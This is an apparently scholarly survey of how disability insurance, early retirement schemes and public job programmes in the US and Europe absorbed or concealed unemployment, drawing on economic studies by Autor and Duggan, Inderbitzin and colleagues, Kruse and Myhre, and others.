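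Of the 2022 SSDI applications that state agencies approved, 47 percent depended on the applicant's age, education and experience as well as health, and 50 percent on health alone. Of those they refused, 36 percent were refused because the applicant could do another kind of work, and 8 percent because the applicant could still do a previous job.

Many applicants who are refused disability benefits later win them on appeal. In *The Growth in the Social Security Disability Rolls* (2006), Autor and Duggan report that about 37 percent of applicants succeeded at the first attempt in a typical year of the 1990s. Of those refused, 58 percent appealed, and more than half of them eventually got the benefit. Appeals also made health less decisive. In 2000, 58 percent of first-stage awards rested on medical evidence alone, compared with only 40 percent of all awards after appeals.

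Claimants need an income while they wait. The Dutch machinist had a year of sick pay before anyone assessed him, so he gave up little by applying. Koning and Lindeboom think this is why people with milder conditions seldom dropped out of the Dutch process. An American who gives up work to apply may go months without income and then be refused benefits. That risk strongly discourages people with jobs from applying, but has much less effect on people who have just lost theirs.

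### Who applies after losing a job

Autor and Duggan's earlier paper, *The Rise in the Disability Rolls and the Decline in Unemployment* (2003), focuses on what they call "conditional applicants", people who would apply for disability insurance if they lost their jobs but not otherwise.

In their model, each worker compares three plans: to quit and apply at once, to work until a layoff and then apply, or to look for another job after every layoff. The best plan depends on how much a period of work is worth to the worker, which is higher for people with good wages and good health. Those who get little from work quit, those who get a lot never apply, and the conditional applicants are in between. The boundary between applying after a layoff and looking for another job is

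upper limit = u × (p ÷ q) × [1 − b(1 − q − s)] ÷ [1 − b(1 − p)]

Here u is the value of a period on the benefit, p is the chance that an application succeeds, q is the chance that an unemployed person finds a job, s is the chance of losing one, and b is the weight that people give to the next period compared with this one.

Autor and Duggan illustrate the model with u = 1, p = 0.5, q = 0.5, s = 0.1 and b = 0.9. The upper limit is then 1.16, and the lower limit, below which people quit at once, is 0.82. If the chance of finding a new job halves to 0.25, the upper limit rises to 1.51 but the lower one stays at 0.82. Many more people would then apply after a layoff, but no more would quit. A higher benefit or an easier medical test raises both limits, the upper one by more.

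A bad job market and disability benefits that are easy to get reinforce each other. According to Autor and Duggan, less educated Americans faced both after Congress relaxed the screening in 1984, giving more weight to pain and to a person's ability to function at work. Demand for their work fell, and the benefit unintentionally became worth more compared with their wages.

Disability benefits came to replace a larger share of low-paid workers' earnings because of how the benefit formula adjusts for wage growth. The formula replaces 90 percent of the lowest slice of a worker's past earnings, 32 percent of the next slice and 15 percent of the rest. Both the past earnings and the boundaries between slices are adjusted for growth in the national average wage. When low wages fall behind the average, the formula credits low-paid workers with higher past earnings than they could get in a job today,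 and it replaces more of those earnings at the higher rates. For a man aged 55 to 61 at the tenth percentile of earnings, cash benefits could replace 52 percent of current earnings in 1979 and 74 percent in 1999. Including the value of Medicare, the figure rose from 67 to 104 percent of his pay and fringe benefits. At the ninetieth percentile, cash benefits rose only from 20 to 24 percent of earnings.

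Autor and Duggan compared states to test whether these forces had changed behaviour. The benefit formula is national, so benefits replace more of a typical wage in low-wage states, and a change in screening should matter more there. To measure layoffs unrelated to disability benefits, they predicted each state's job losses from how its industries were doing in the rest of the country. For example, they would predict job losses in a state with many steelworks when steel declined elsewhere.

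By the late 1990s, a given loss of jobs led to two to three times as many disability applications as before 1984. High school dropouts who lost their jobs also became much more likely to leave the labour force. Autor and Duggan give the increase as 60 percent in their introduction but as a doubling in their abstract. They calculate that the change lowered the measured US unemployment rate by half a percentage point, because people outside the labour force do not count as unemployed. In 1999, about one in ten male high school dropouts aged 40 to 54 was on SSDI, compared with one in forty men of that age with more schooling.

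Their method cannot separate the effect of easier screening from that of the higher replacement rate. In *The Disability Option* (2018), Michaud and Wiczer isolate the effect of wages, though only in a simulated economy. In their model, falling wages at the bottom of the pay scale raised the number of awards by 27 percent in the 1980s and 1990s, and an ageing population mattered more after that.

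In 2006, Autor and Duggan wrote that SSDI worked much like "a long-term unemployment insurance program for the unemployable". They warned that the share of Americans aged 25 to 64 receiving it would soon rise from 4.1 percent to more than 6 percent if people kept joining and leaving the program at the same rates.

### The American decline

The share of Americans aged 18 to 66 receiving SSDI never reached 6 percent. It rose from less than 2 percent in the late 1980s to about 4.2 percent in 2013, then fell to about 3.3 percent in 2024, according to *Accounting for the Rise and Fall of Disability Insurance Enrollment* (2026), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of a study by Deshpande, Kellogg and colleagues. The study, *Explaining the Historical Rise and Recent Decline in Social Security Disability Insurance* (2026), used a tenth of all Social Security records from 1970 to 2022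 to follow individuals from application to award or refusal, and then until they left the programme.

About 55 percent of the increase in the 1990s and 2000s came from people joining at higher rates, 25 percent from people leaving at lower rates, and the rest from changes in the population, such as ageing. Low-skilled women made up a disproportionate share of new entrants, which makes it harder to attribute the whole rise to redundant factory workers. Autor and Duggan had noted that as more women took jobs, more of them had worked long enough to qualify. Some of the women who joined in those years may have been no sicker or worse off than their mothers, who had never had the insurance.

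The fall in enrolment between 2010 and 2019 is easier to trace to the job market. Fewer applications account for 57 to 69 percent of it, and a lower success rate accounts for 19 to 31 percent. Most of the drop in applications came from men, especially younger men, while older women applied as often as before. The earnings of low- and middle-skilled men rose substantially in the same years. Deshpande and colleagues estimate that better jobs for less-skilled men explain 57 percent of the fall in applications, and nearly all of the fall among men.

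The main alternative explanations account for little of the fall in applications. Judges who hear appeals became stricter after retraining in 2008, the Social Security Administration closed local offices, and more people could get public health insurance without a disability benefit. Changes in health and the opioid crisis also explain little of the fall, and ageing should have increased applications. The retraining did lower the success rate of younger women, probably because their claims more often involved mental illness and other conditions that are hard to verify.

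*Men's Health and Disability Applications*, from the Center for Retirement Research, describes a study that used two national health surveys and found that declining health probably raised the share of men who could qualify for the benefit by more than 15 percent between the mid-1990s and the mid-2010s. Autor and Duggan had assumed that health was improving. If the later study is right, worsening health explains some of the earlier rise that they attributed to wages and screening. Worsening health would also make the decline in applications after 2013 more striking, because fewer men applied when more could have qualified.

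### Norwegian bankruptcies

This evidence does not directly show what happens to a particular person who loses a job. Comparing people who were laid off with people who were not would be misleading, because employers may be quicker to dismiss workers whose health is already failing. Bratsberg and colleagues avoided this problem by studying bankruptcies in Norway, in which healthy and unhealthy workers lost their jobs together.

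They studied full-time workers aged 20 to 63 at single-site private firms with more than ten employees, excluding people who had recently spent long on benefits. The sample had about 700,000 observations from three starting years, 1993, 1997 and 2001. They compared workers whose firm went bankrupt within four years with similar workers whose firm stayed roughly the same size or grew, and checked who was on a permanent disability pension after six years.

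Men in the bankrupt firms were 2.0 percentage points more likely to be on the pension than men in the stable firms. This understates the effect of losing a job, because 22 percent of the men in the stable firms also lost theirs over four years, according to Bratsberg and colleagues. Dividing 2.0 by the remaining 0.78 gives an effect of about 2.6 points for job loss itself. A man with a 2.1 percent risk of a disability pension would therefore have a 4.7 percent risk after losing his job. For women, the risk rose by 1.6 points, or about half.

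These risks are small for any one person, but about 31 percent of the workers in the data lost a job over four years. If each of them had the same extra risk as the workers in bankrupt firms, job loss accounted for 28 percent of new disability pensions among men and 13 percent among women. Bratsberg and colleagues call this assumption questionable. Workers who get notice of a layoff have more time to find another job than those whose firm collapses, and they do not have to compete with all their colleagues for the same vacancies.

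Earlier Norwegian research found much smaller effects than Bratsberg and colleagues did. One study put the increase in disability after a large cut in staff at 24 percent, compared with their 121 percent for men. That study relied on employment registers, in which a firm bought by another company can look like one that has closed. Almost 60 percent of the workers in firms that disappeared from the registers had been through a takeover, and most of them probably kept their jobs. When Bratsberg and colleagues applied the older definition to their own data, they reproduced the earlier result.

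The workers in the failing firms had less education and lower pay than the others, which could mean their health was worse to begin with. Bratsberg and colleagues adjusted for education and pay and found no significant difference in sick leave between the two groups in the year before the study period began.

The effect also depended on the local job market. Where the chances of finding new work were one standard deviation better, the increase in temporary or permanent disability caused by bankruptcy was 1.2 points smaller among men and 3.1 points smaller among women. Nearby vacancies would matter less if bankruptcy affected people only by making them ill at once. Some did become ill, since men's death rates also rose after job loss, so the estimates combine people whose health suffered with people whose health stayed the same but whose job prospects worsened.

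Few of them moved quickly onto a pension. On average, the first payment of the permanent pension came three years after the date on which officials considered a person disabled. Almost a quarter of those who entered in 2005 had already been drawing unemployment or other benefits twelve years earlier. A study that follows workers for only a year or two after a layoff would miss most of these cases.

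Workers who were old enough for a state-subsidised early pension were an exception. Bankruptcy made them much more likely to stop working, but no more likely to go onto disability benefits. They could take the early pension instead, which was easier to get and did not require a doctor's assessment.

### What "hidden unemployment" leaves out

The phrase "hidden unemployment" can suggest that the people it describes are healthy and on the wrong benefit. If they were, a better job market should mainly reduce applications from people with mild conditions, who could most easily return to work.

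In the United States, by contrast, Deshpande and colleagues found that the fall in disability applications after 2010 came disproportionately from people with moderate to severe conditions who had recently been working. Many of them would probably have qualified for benefits, but more of them worked when jobs were plentiful and paid better. A man with a bad back may be unable to find work when employers have fifty applicants to choose from, but may be hired when they have only two.

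This is hard to reconcile with Deshpande and Lockwood's finding that recipients with less severe conditions were more likely to have been through a mass layoff. If layoffs bring milder cases into the programme, a recovery should keep them out. One conjecture that would explain both results is that people with milder conditions had other problems that a recovery did not solve, such as living in a town where the jobs never came back.

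The American evidence also implies that the Dutch percentages do not measure a fixed share of recipients who are "really" unemployed, because how many recipients would work in a better job market depends on how much better it is. The British estimate by Beatty, Fothergill and colleagues, for example, depends on their choice of prosperous southern England as the standard.

In the Netherlands, an unemployed person who falls ill can move from unemployment benefit to sickness benefit, and after two years can apply for disability insurance. Someone whose unemployment benefit is about to run out can gain up to 13 weeks of extra payments by waiting until the last moment to report sick. In *Sick or Unemployed?* (2025), Koning and Prudon looked for signs of this delay in about a million spells of unemployment that began between 2013 and 2015. They found that people were 30 percent more likely to switch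 to sickness benefit in the month their unemployment benefit ended than in earlier months.

Koning and Prudon's records of medical treatment show that people who switched from unemployment to sickness benefit in the last month had been about as ill as those who switched earlier. This suggests that the late group were not simply extending their benefits, because they should then have been healthier. Many had probably not known that they could claim sickness benefit. Two months before the unemployment benefit ends, the agency sends a letter explaining that the right to sickness benefit will end too. Before they switched, these people had counted as jobseekers and had to apply for four jobs a month, although they were too ill to work.

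## How European early retirement schemes removed older workers from the labour force

Unlike disability insurance, most early retirement schemes required only the right age, a long work record and an employer willing to let the worker go.

In the 1970s, about four in five men aged 55 to 64 had jobs in France, Germany and the Netherlands. By the 1990s the share was one in three in France and about 40 percent in the other two countries, as Ebbinghaus reports in *When Labour and Capital Collude*. The fall includes men who left work by any route, including disability insurance and ordinary unemployment. An industrial economy could keep most men of this age in work, as Japan did. Four in five of them still had jobs there in the 1990s, although large companies had often pushed them into worse ones.

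### A bargain between firms, unions and governments

Long-serving workers were expensive because pay rose with seniority, and laws or collective agreements often made them hard to dismiss. Early pensions helped firms remove these workers without a strike. Many employers also believed that older staff were less productive, though Ebbinghaus notes there is little evidence for this. Employers preferred schemes that let them choose who left, so they could keep the skilled workers they needed.

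A miner or steelworker who retired early gained several years of leisure after a hard working life, and being retired carried less stigma than being on the dole. But managers and colleagues sometimes pressured older workers to leave, so not everyone who volunteered had a free choice.

Unions wanted to cut unemployment by reducing the number of people looking for work. Some, such as the German metalworkers' union, campaigned for a shorter working week, while the German chemical workers' union preferred earlier retirement. Early retirement also appealed to unions because older men were overrepresented among their members and activists. Governments supported the schemes because they were popular and lowered the unemployment count.

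People who did not benefit from the schemes paid much of the cost. Large industrial firms found the schemes easier to use than small firms or service companies did, but all of them paid into the social insurance funds. Rising contributions made it more expensive to employ everyone still at work. Young people looking for a first job were not represented in the negotiations.

Ebbinghaus calls this "collusion", but he also argues that the trend was partly unintended. In the 1960s and early 1970s, lawmakers, courts and officials in several countries made allowances for older unemployed people because they had trouble finding new jobs. When mass unemployment followed the 1973 oil crisis, those allowances became a common way to leave work.

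### France, Germany, the Netherlands and Belgium

The French government began paying for early retirement at restructuring firms in 1963. In the early 1970s, people who lost their jobs at 60 or over gained a guaranteed income until they could draw a pension at 65. By 1981, a scheme called the solidarity contract also covered people who left their jobs voluntarily at 55 or over.

In 1983 France lowered the normal pension age to 60 for people with 37.5 years of contributions. Ebbinghaus explains that the government did this partly to move costs from unemployment insurance to the pension system, which paid less. But France then guaranteed an income to people who lost their jobs at 57 or over, so the usual age for leaving work could fall again. It later provided the same kind of support by exempting older unemployed people from job search.

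Germany had no early retirement age until a 1972 law let men with 35 years of contributions retire at 63 and women at 60, without a pension reduction. Long-term unemployed people could also draw a pension at 60. Firms therefore dismissed workers at about 59, and unemployment insurance paid them for about a year until their pensions began. When Germany later lengthened unemployment benefits, firms could dismiss workers up to three years before their pensions began. In 1984 the government introduced a special early retirement scheme, partly to head off demands for a shorter working week, but it lasted only four years.

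German firms and workers even used a scheme meant for gradual retirement to end work early. The scheme offered five years of part-time work on part-time pay, but people could work full time for the first two and a half years and then stop.

In the Netherlands, employers and unions introduced early retirement sector by sector between 1975 and 1982. Workers paid for part of it by accepting smaller wage rises, and taxpayers paid for part once contributions became tax-deductible in 1980. De Vos and colleagues call the schemes "an offer too good to refuse". Someone who worked a year past the earliest retirement date gave up that year's benefit and got no higher pension later. The loss was equivalent to a tax of more than 100 percent on the year's earnings.

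Dutch workers without such a scheme could use unemployment insurance instead. From 1984, people aged 57 and a half or over could draw it, at the usual 70 percent of their former wage, until their state pension began at 65. Until 2004 they did not have to look for work.

In Belgium, a national agreement between employers and unions in 1974 split the cost of early retirement between the unemployment fund and the firm. A worker dismissed at 60 or over received unemployment benefit, and his former employer added half the difference between the benefit and his old net wage. If the benefit replaced 60 percent of his net wage, for example, the firm added another 20 percent of it.

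Sweden and Denmark had some of the most generous pensions in Europe, but a larger share of their older men worked than in France, Germany or the Netherlands. Sweden let people aged 60 to 64 combine a partial pension with part-time work, and about a quarter of employed people in that age group did so. Many of the French, German and Dutch schemes paid only people who stopped work completely.

### Austria's steel regions

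National figures cannot show how many of these people would have stopped work anyway. An Austrian programme gives much better evidence because it covered only some districts and lasted only five years.

After the Second World War, Austria nationalised its steel industry to keep the Soviet Union from taking it over. From the mid-1970s the state company lost money, and the government covered the losses until a speculation scandal in 1986. New managers then closed plants and cut jobs. In June 1988 the government responded with the Regional Extended Benefit Program, which extended unemployment benefits for some older workers from one year to four.

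To qualify, people had to be at least 50 when they became unemployed, to have worked for 15 of the previous 25 years, and to have lived for at least six months in one of 28 districts, out of about 100 in the country. They did not have to be steelworkers. *Extended Unemployment Benefits and Early Retirement* (Inderbitzin, Staubli and Zweimüller, 2015) reports that steel provided about 17 percent of jobs in these districts and 5 percent elsewhere, but that unemployment in the 28 districts had been no higher than elsewhere before the programme began. The social affairs minister, a Social Democrat, chose the districts. Opposition parties and the press accused the government of favouring its own supporters, though the large share of steel jobs is also a plausible reason for the choice.

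Unemployment benefit replaced only about 55 percent of a worker's net wage, but older workers could use it until they qualified for something better. At 59, an unemployed man could switch to a special income support that paid 25 percent more, and at 60 he could draw his old-age pension. Disability insurance also became easier to get at 55, when the requirement to have lost more than half of one's capacity to work was applied only to the applicant's own occupation, rather than to any occupation he could do.

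Before the programme, a man could stop work for good at 58, spend a year on unemployment benefit and another on special income support, and then retire. With the programme's four years of unemployment benefit, he could stop at 55. If he expected to get a disability pension under the easier test, he could stop at 51 instead of 54.

Inderbitzin and colleagues examined 81,637 spells of unemployment that began between 1985 and 1995 among men aged 50 to 57, and compared how outcomes changed in the programme's districts and in the rest of Austria. They left out steelworkers, whose prospects were worsening for other reasons. They counted a man as having retired early if he went from unemployment onto a pension and never again earned more than about €300 in a month. The table shows, in percentage points, how much the programme changed the share of job losers who retired early.

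| Age at job loss | All early retirement | Through disability insurance | Without disability insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, 50–54 | +15.6 | +12.0 | +3.6 |
| Men, 55–57 | +14.5 | −9.5 | +24.0 |
| Women, 50–52 | +28.6 | −6 | +34.5 |

Before the programme, about a quarter of men who lost their jobs at 50 to 54 retired early. The programme raised that share by more than half, mostly because more men later went onto disability insurance. Economists call this "programme complementarity", meaning that one benefit supports people until they can get another.

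Almost all of the extra disability claims in this group came after the men turned 55. Men who lost their jobs at 50 ran out of unemployment benefit at 54. Of those who retired through disability insurance, 71 percent waited another year on means-tested assistance to reach the easier test at 55. The timing suggests that the rules mattered more than any sudden decline in health. But some of the men may still have been sick, since a sick man also had good reason to wait for a test he was more likely to pass.

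Men aged 55 to 57 could already apply for a disability pension under the easier test, and the programme gave them an alternative. Many stayed on unemployment benefit until their old-age pension, even though 83 percent of them would have received more at first from a disability pension. Each year on unemployment benefit counted as a year of contributions and raised their later pension by about 2 percent. Counting all payments up to the age of 78, disability insurance would have paid more for 52 percent of these men without the programme, but for only 21 percent with it.

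The programme had a larger effect on women aged 50 to 52, because they could draw an old-age pension at 55. Four years of unemployment benefit and a year of special income support covered many of them until that age.

The decline of steel probably did not cause these changes. Once the programme closed, early retirement in the chosen districts returned to its earlier level relative to the rest of the country. There was no effect among men aged 45 to 49, who were too young for the programme, or among men aged 58 and 59, who could already retire without it. The results were similar when Inderbitzin and colleagues compared only people who lived within 30 minutes' drive of the boundary.

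The programme also changed who lost their jobs. While it lasted, more older men became unemployed in the districts it covered, and they had longer service and higher wages than those who lost their jobs elsewhere. Many came from the machinery industry. Rudolf Winter-Ebmer argued in an earlier study that firms were using the programme to get rid of expensive older workers. The pattern is consistent with employers passing the cost of layoffs to a common fund, although some workers may have wanted to leave too. New claims also jumped in the last quarter of 1991, just before the government removed six districts from the programme and tightened its rules.

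Men who qualified at 50 to 54 worked about nine months less before age 65 than they otherwise would have, and those who qualified at 55 to 57 worked about four months less. These averages are modest because many men would have retired anyway and many others went back to work. Retiring early may also have harmed some of the men, since *Fatal Attraction?* (Kuhn, Staubli and colleagues, 2019) found that it raised their risk of premature death.

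Inderbitzin and colleagues calculated that the programme cost the government €12,089 for each person who qualified, about seven times the €1,713 it would have cost if nobody had changed their behaviour. For the programme to be worth its cost, an extra euro would have to be worth about seven times as much to an older unemployed person as to someone in work.

How much more it is worth depends on how strongly people dislike a fall in income, which economists measure with a number called risk aversion. Without the programme, benefits over five years replaced about 42 percent of a worker's net income, so

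value of an extra euro to the unemployed person ÷ its value to the worker = (1 ÷ 0.42)^risk aversion

With a risk aversion of 1, the euro is worth about 2.4 times as much to the unemployed person. It is worth seven times as much only when risk aversion reaches 2.25. Estimates based on how people respond to wages and other income range from 0.15 to 1.78, so Inderbitzin and colleagues conclude that the programme was probably too generous, though they acknowledge that economists disagree about the right value for risk aversion. Their calculation leaves out the value of avoiding strikes or unrest in the steel towns, which may have mattered a good deal to the government.

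### Did early retirement create jobs for the young?

Politicians often defended early retirement as a way to help young people. In Lille in 1981, the French prime minister Pierre Mauroy asked older workers to retire at 55 to "provide jobs for your sons and daughters". In its 1987 manifesto, the British Labour Party promised to open the Job Release Scheme, an early retirement programme, to men over 60, which it said could take up to 160,000 people out of unemployment.

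The argument for early retirement schemes assumes that an economy has a fixed number of jobs. If there are 100 jobs and 110 people who want them, retiring ten older workers leaves a job for everyone else. Gruber, Milligan and Wise (2010), in *Introduction and Summary*, call this the "boxed economy" view, and other economists call it the "lump of labour" theory.

There are good reasons to doubt that early retirement opens jobs for other people. If firms and workers pay higher contributions to support the retired, hiring becomes more expensive and some jobs may disappear. A firm that retires a machinist because it has closed his production line has no vacancy to fill. Some schemes required employers to replace the people who left, but Ebbinghaus notes that these obligations were hard to enforce.

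Gruber and colleagues brought together research on twelve rich countries. They first looked at women, whose entry into the labour market would have put many men out of work if the number of jobs were fixed. Between 1983 and the early 2000s, women's employment rate rose by an average of 23 percentage points in the six countries where it grew most, while men's fell by 2 points. In the other six, women's rate rose by only 6 points and men's fell by 4.

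They then compared countries by how strongly their pension rules penalised work. For each year after the earliest retirement age, they calculated the pension wealth a person lost by working, as a share of that year's pay, and added up these shares to age 69. Countries with higher totals had many more older men out of the labour force, but their youth unemployment was no lower and, if anything, slightly higher.

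Pension reforms within countries produced similar results. In the four years after the German reform of 1972, the employment rate fell by about 7 percentage points among people aged 55 to 64 and by 2 points among people aged 20 to 24, whose unemployment rate rose by 1.7 points. Denmark introduced an early retirement benefit in 1979. By 1983 the employment rate of men aged 61 to 65 had fallen by almost 23 points, but youth employment had also fallen by about 4 points and youth unemployment had risen by about the same amount.

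Employment among men in their early sixties fell in both France and Britain until 1983. It then kept falling in France but soon levelled off in Britain, where the Job Release Scheme closed in the late 1980s. Young French people did no better than young British people over the next ten years, which suggests that older workers had not been keeping young people out of work.

A recession can reduce employment at every age, which would hide any jobs that early retirement created. Gruber and colleagues therefore adjusted the figures for economic growth, income per person and the size of manufacturing, and found much the same pattern. They also looked for reforms that governments had not introduced in response to youth unemployment, because reforms made for that reason might have coincided with a worsening job market for the young.

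Their Danish example may not meet that condition. They argue that youth unemployment probably didn't prompt the reform because it had changed little beforehand. But they also quote the Danish labour minister, who told parliament in 1978, in connection with the same benefit, that youth unemployment was perhaps the most serious problem of the day. The results from the twelve countries are still strong evidence against the idea that every retirement frees a job for a young person, though they don't rule out smaller gains in particular firms or towns.

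Lalive, Landais and Zweimüller, as cited by Inderbitzin and colleagues, found that people in the Austrian programme's districts who did not qualify for the longer benefits got jobs faster than similar people elsewhere, probably because fewer older people were competing with them for the same vacancies. This does not mean that the programme created jobs, and the people who benefited were not necessarily young.

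Studies of individual firms disagree about whether keeping older workers in their jobs reduces employment among the young. After Italy suddenly raised its pension age in 2011, Boeri, Garibaldi and Moen found that firms with more workers who had to postpone retirement hired fewer young people. But Carta, D'Amuri and von Wachter found that Italian firms that had to keep more older workers also employed more young ones. Early retirement can also help older jobseekers. In Norway, Vigtel found that firms became more willing to hire older people who could retire sooner, perhaps because the firms would have to keep a poor hire for fewer years.

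### Norwegian workers who just missed an early pension

Displaced workers who cannot retire early might go back to work or move to another benefit. In *Early retirement provision for elderly displaced workers*, Kruse and Myhre (2022) studied this in Norway, where a few weeks' difference in age could decide whether someone got an early pension.

Norway's early retirement scheme, AFP, began in 1988. In the private sector it covered firms that joined through a collective agreement, and the firms and the state shared the cost. From 1998, members could draw a pension at 62, five years before the normal pension age. In the 2000s the scheme paid about $24,000 to $27,000 a year and did not reduce the old-age pension that followed. People who kept working while drawing it lost almost a dollar of benefit for every dollar they earned above a small allowance.

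Workers normally had to be employed by a member firm on the day they claimed. If the firm went bankrupt, they kept their right to the pension for 52 weeks plus their notice period, which ranged from one to six months. A machinist with one month's notice could therefore still retire at 62 if he was at least 60 years and 11 months old when his employer failed, but a colleague a month younger lost up to five years of pension.

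Kruse and Myhre studied 223 workers, each within a year of their own cut-off, from 127 firms that went bankrupt between 2001 and 2010. Neither the workers nor their employers could easily have timed a bankruptcy around a worker's birthday, so workers just above and just below the cut-off should otherwise have been alike.

About 48 percent of those who just missed the pension drew disability insurance at some point between 62 and 67, compared with about 12 percent of those who just qualified. Those who just missed it received $61,600 less in early pension over those years, on average, but $42,500 more in other benefits, which replaced 69 percent of the lost pension. Disability insurance provided $31,400 of the additional benefits and unemployment insurance $7,700. The shift was largest among people with low pay or little education and among manufacturing workers.

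Workers who missed out on the pension were not noticeably more likely to return to work. About half of the workers on each side of the cut-off had a job at some point between the ages of 62 and 67. But the sample is so small that missing out on the pension could have raised employment by as much as 27 percentage points without showing up clearly in the data.

Even if a third of these workers claimed a disability benefit because they had no pension, many of them may have been ill. They all had to satisfy a doctor, and illness is common at their age. Some of those who got the pension probably had similar health problems, such as bad backs or weak hearts, but had no reason to apply for a disability benefit that paid slightly less. An early retirement scheme can therefore hide disability. Disability insurance can also hide unemployment, and Norwegian officials may have taken the workers' poor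 job prospects into account, as the law allowed.

The early pension added little to people's incomes because so many would otherwise have received another benefit. Kruse and Myhre estimate that access to it was worth about $2,200 a year to each worker and cost the state about $7,400, though both figures are imprecise. In a calculation like the one Inderbitzin and colleagues made for Austria, the pension was worth its cost only if risk aversion was at least 5.9.

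Kruse and Myhre also looked at firms that shed at least 30 percent of their staff in a month without going bankrupt. Departures from these firms were spread unevenly around the cut-off. Some firms may have kept people on until they qualified, or some workers may have volunteered to leave once their pension was safe. Either explanation would fit the older bargain between firms and their workers.

The Norwegian results may not apply to people further from retirement. Kyyrä and Pesola found that when Finland raised the eligibility age for extended unemployment benefits from 55 to 57, people worked more over the rest of their careers and did not move to other programmes.

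## How public job programmes absorbed the unemployed

Public job programmes, unlike early retirement schemes, pay people to work. Governments have created emergency public works during a depression, funded temporary jobs, and hired more permanent staff than their services needed.

| Form | Who hires | Pay | How long | Is the transfer visible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency works | A national agency created for the purpose | A fixed monthly sum | Until the worker finds a job or the agency closes | Yes, relief is the stated purpose |
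| Job-creation schemes | Local governments, charities and special companies, with national money | Often the normal wage for the work | Usually a year or two | Partly, since the budget shows the cost but the unemployment rate leaves out the participants |
| Swollen public payrolls | Ordinary public employers | Normal public-sector pay | Often until retirement | Hardly, since the cost appears as spending on public services |

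Only the swollen payroll clearly passes all three tests for a covert channel.

### The Works Progress Administration

The United States had no nationwide unemployment insurance until 1938. A machinist who lost his job in 1935 could instead apply to the Works Progress Administration (WPA), which began that year. The WPA employed only one person per family. This rule excluded other unemployed members of the family, so it makes sense only if the agency's main aim was to give each household an income.

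The Works Progress Administration (WPA) paid a monthly "security" wage that varied by skill, region, population density and cost of living. According to the WPA's *The Works Program in Review* (1936), average earnings on this scale were about $46 in March 1936. The work had no fixed end date, and many people still needed it years later. The WPA (1939) counted 2.55 million people on its projects at the end of June 1939.

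About 8.5 million people worked for the WPA at some point before it closed in 1943, according to its *Final Report on the Work Projects Administration* (1946), and nearly a quarter of American families depended on its wages. Opponents called the work "leaf raking", but the programme was hardly hidden, so the theory that politicians disguise transfers to get them past voters does not explain it well.

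### Federal money for local jobs

In the 1970s the federal government left the hiring to state and local governments. The Comprehensive Employment and Training Act (CETA) of 1973 gave money to cities and counties with more than 100,000 people, and to state governors for the remaining areas. These governments used part of the money to create public service jobs. In 1977 Congress added nearly $6 billion for these jobs to speed up recovery from a recession.

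A city could use a federal job grant for jobs it would have funded anyway. Suppose it plans to hire ten gardeners with local taxes. If Washington offers to pay for ten jobs, the city can charge the gardeners to the federal grant and cut its taxes. Federal records show ten new jobs, but the city employs no more people than it had planned. Economists call this fiscal substitution. It is a form of displacement, which occurs whenever a subsidised job replaces one that would have existed without the subsidy.

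Displacement makes each additional job more expensive:

cost of an additional job = cost of a subsidised job ÷ (1 − share that would have existed anyway)

If a job costs $10,000 a year and 40 percent of the jobs would have existed anyway, each additional job costs $10,000 ÷ 0.6, or about $16,700. The money spent on the jobs that would have existed anyway is aid to the city rather than to the unemployed, though it is not necessarily wasted, because the city can spend what it saves on other services or return it to taxpayers.

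Federal rules prohibited such substitution, but the Labor Department had too few staff to enforce them. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Comprehensive Employment and Training Act* lists ineligible participants and temporary jobs that local taxes had previously financed among the programme's main problems. But Cook, Adams and Rawlins found that substitution was relatively low between 1976 and 1978, and that the programme worked well in those years, when cities had good applicants and real jobs for them to learn.

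In 1978 the government restricted the jobs to the most disadvantaged workers. Cook and colleagues conclude that the restriction was not effective, mainly because of the employers. The people most useful to a city are often those it would have hired with its own money. Reserving the jobs for people the city would never have hired should reduce the displacement of city-funded jobs, but it also gives the city less reason to take part or to train anyone.

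Johnson and Lopez (1997) argue in *Shattering the Myth of Failure* that American public job creation has a far better record than most people think, and they attribute much of CETA's poor reputation to press reports of alleged fraud and abuse. Closing the programme saved less than its wage bill, because some former participants went on to need public support. The Government Accountability Office's *Implementation of the Phaseout of CETA Public Service Jobs* reports that slightly more than half of those who were unemployed after losing these jobs drew public assistance. They received about $300 a month, $353 less than their old pay, so assistance cost nearly half as much as their jobs had.

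### East Germany after 1990

Between 1990 and 1992, regular employment in East Germany fell from more than 9 million jobs to just under 6 million. Job-creation schemes employed an average of 388,000 people in 1992, or about one for every 15 regular jobs. Bergemann, Pohlan and Uhlendorff (2017), in *The Impact of Participation in Job Creation Schemes in Turbulent Times*, put the cost that year at 10.4 billion marks, or 4.4 percent of East German GDP. That is about 27,000 marks per job.

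A firm, public authority or charity first had to propose a project that benefited the community and would not go ahead without the subsidy. The local labour office was formally responsible for choosing the participants, but special non-profit companies ran many of the larger projects and influenced who got in. These companies preferred young, educated men, who were not the people the schemes were meant to help.

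Participants received the wage that unions and employers had agreed for similar unsubsidised work, and the subsidy covered some or all of it. The jobs typically lasted a year, though some lasted two or three. They also renewed participants' right to unemployment benefit, so someone whose benefit was running out could work on a scheme for a year and then claim again.

When a plant closed soon after reunification, the labour office often enrolled its entire workforce in one large scheme. The workers might dismantle the plant or clean up its pollution. A machinist could thus lose his job but keep working at the same site with the same colleagues. A smaller scheme employed older people until they could retire.

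The cost was visible, but the official unemployment rate left out many people without regular work. It was about 10 percent in 1991. Bergemann and colleagues also count people in job-creation schemes, training, early retirement and short-time work, which raises the rate to 25 percent for that year and gives 35 percent for 1992.

They also report more than 2.5 million participants between 1991 and 1999. This is probably a count of years worked rather than different people, because their yearly averages add up to about 2.6 million. The Federal Employment Agency alone spent about 52 billion marks on the schemes over the period, or roughly 20,000 marks per year worked. Hujer and Thomsen put spending on the schemes in Germany as a whole at more than €23 billion between 1997 and 2003, for about 1.6 million participants.

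### Ordinary payrolls

A government can also support people without any special programme, by hiring more clerks, porters or forest wardens than it needs. This support is much harder to detect, because the surplus workers are on the same payroll as people whose work is essential. Researchers have to estimate how many people the government would employ, and at what wage, if it cared only about the services they provide.

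In *Redistributive Public Employment* (2000), Alesina, Baqir and Easterly argue that politicians use public jobs to redistribute income when voters would oppose doing so openly through taxes and transfers. They found that American cities with more income inequality and more ethnic diversity employ significantly more people. This fits their theory, but unequal cities could instead be hiring more because they need more police officers and social workers, which is hard to rule out by comparing cities.

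Alesina, Danninger and Rostagno came closer to measuring the transfer in their study of Italy, *Redistribution through Public Employment* (2001). They used the richer north as a guide to what the poorer south would need, and looked for a subsidy in both the number of public jobs and their pay. Italy paid public employees on national scales, so the same salary bought more in the south, where living costs were lower.

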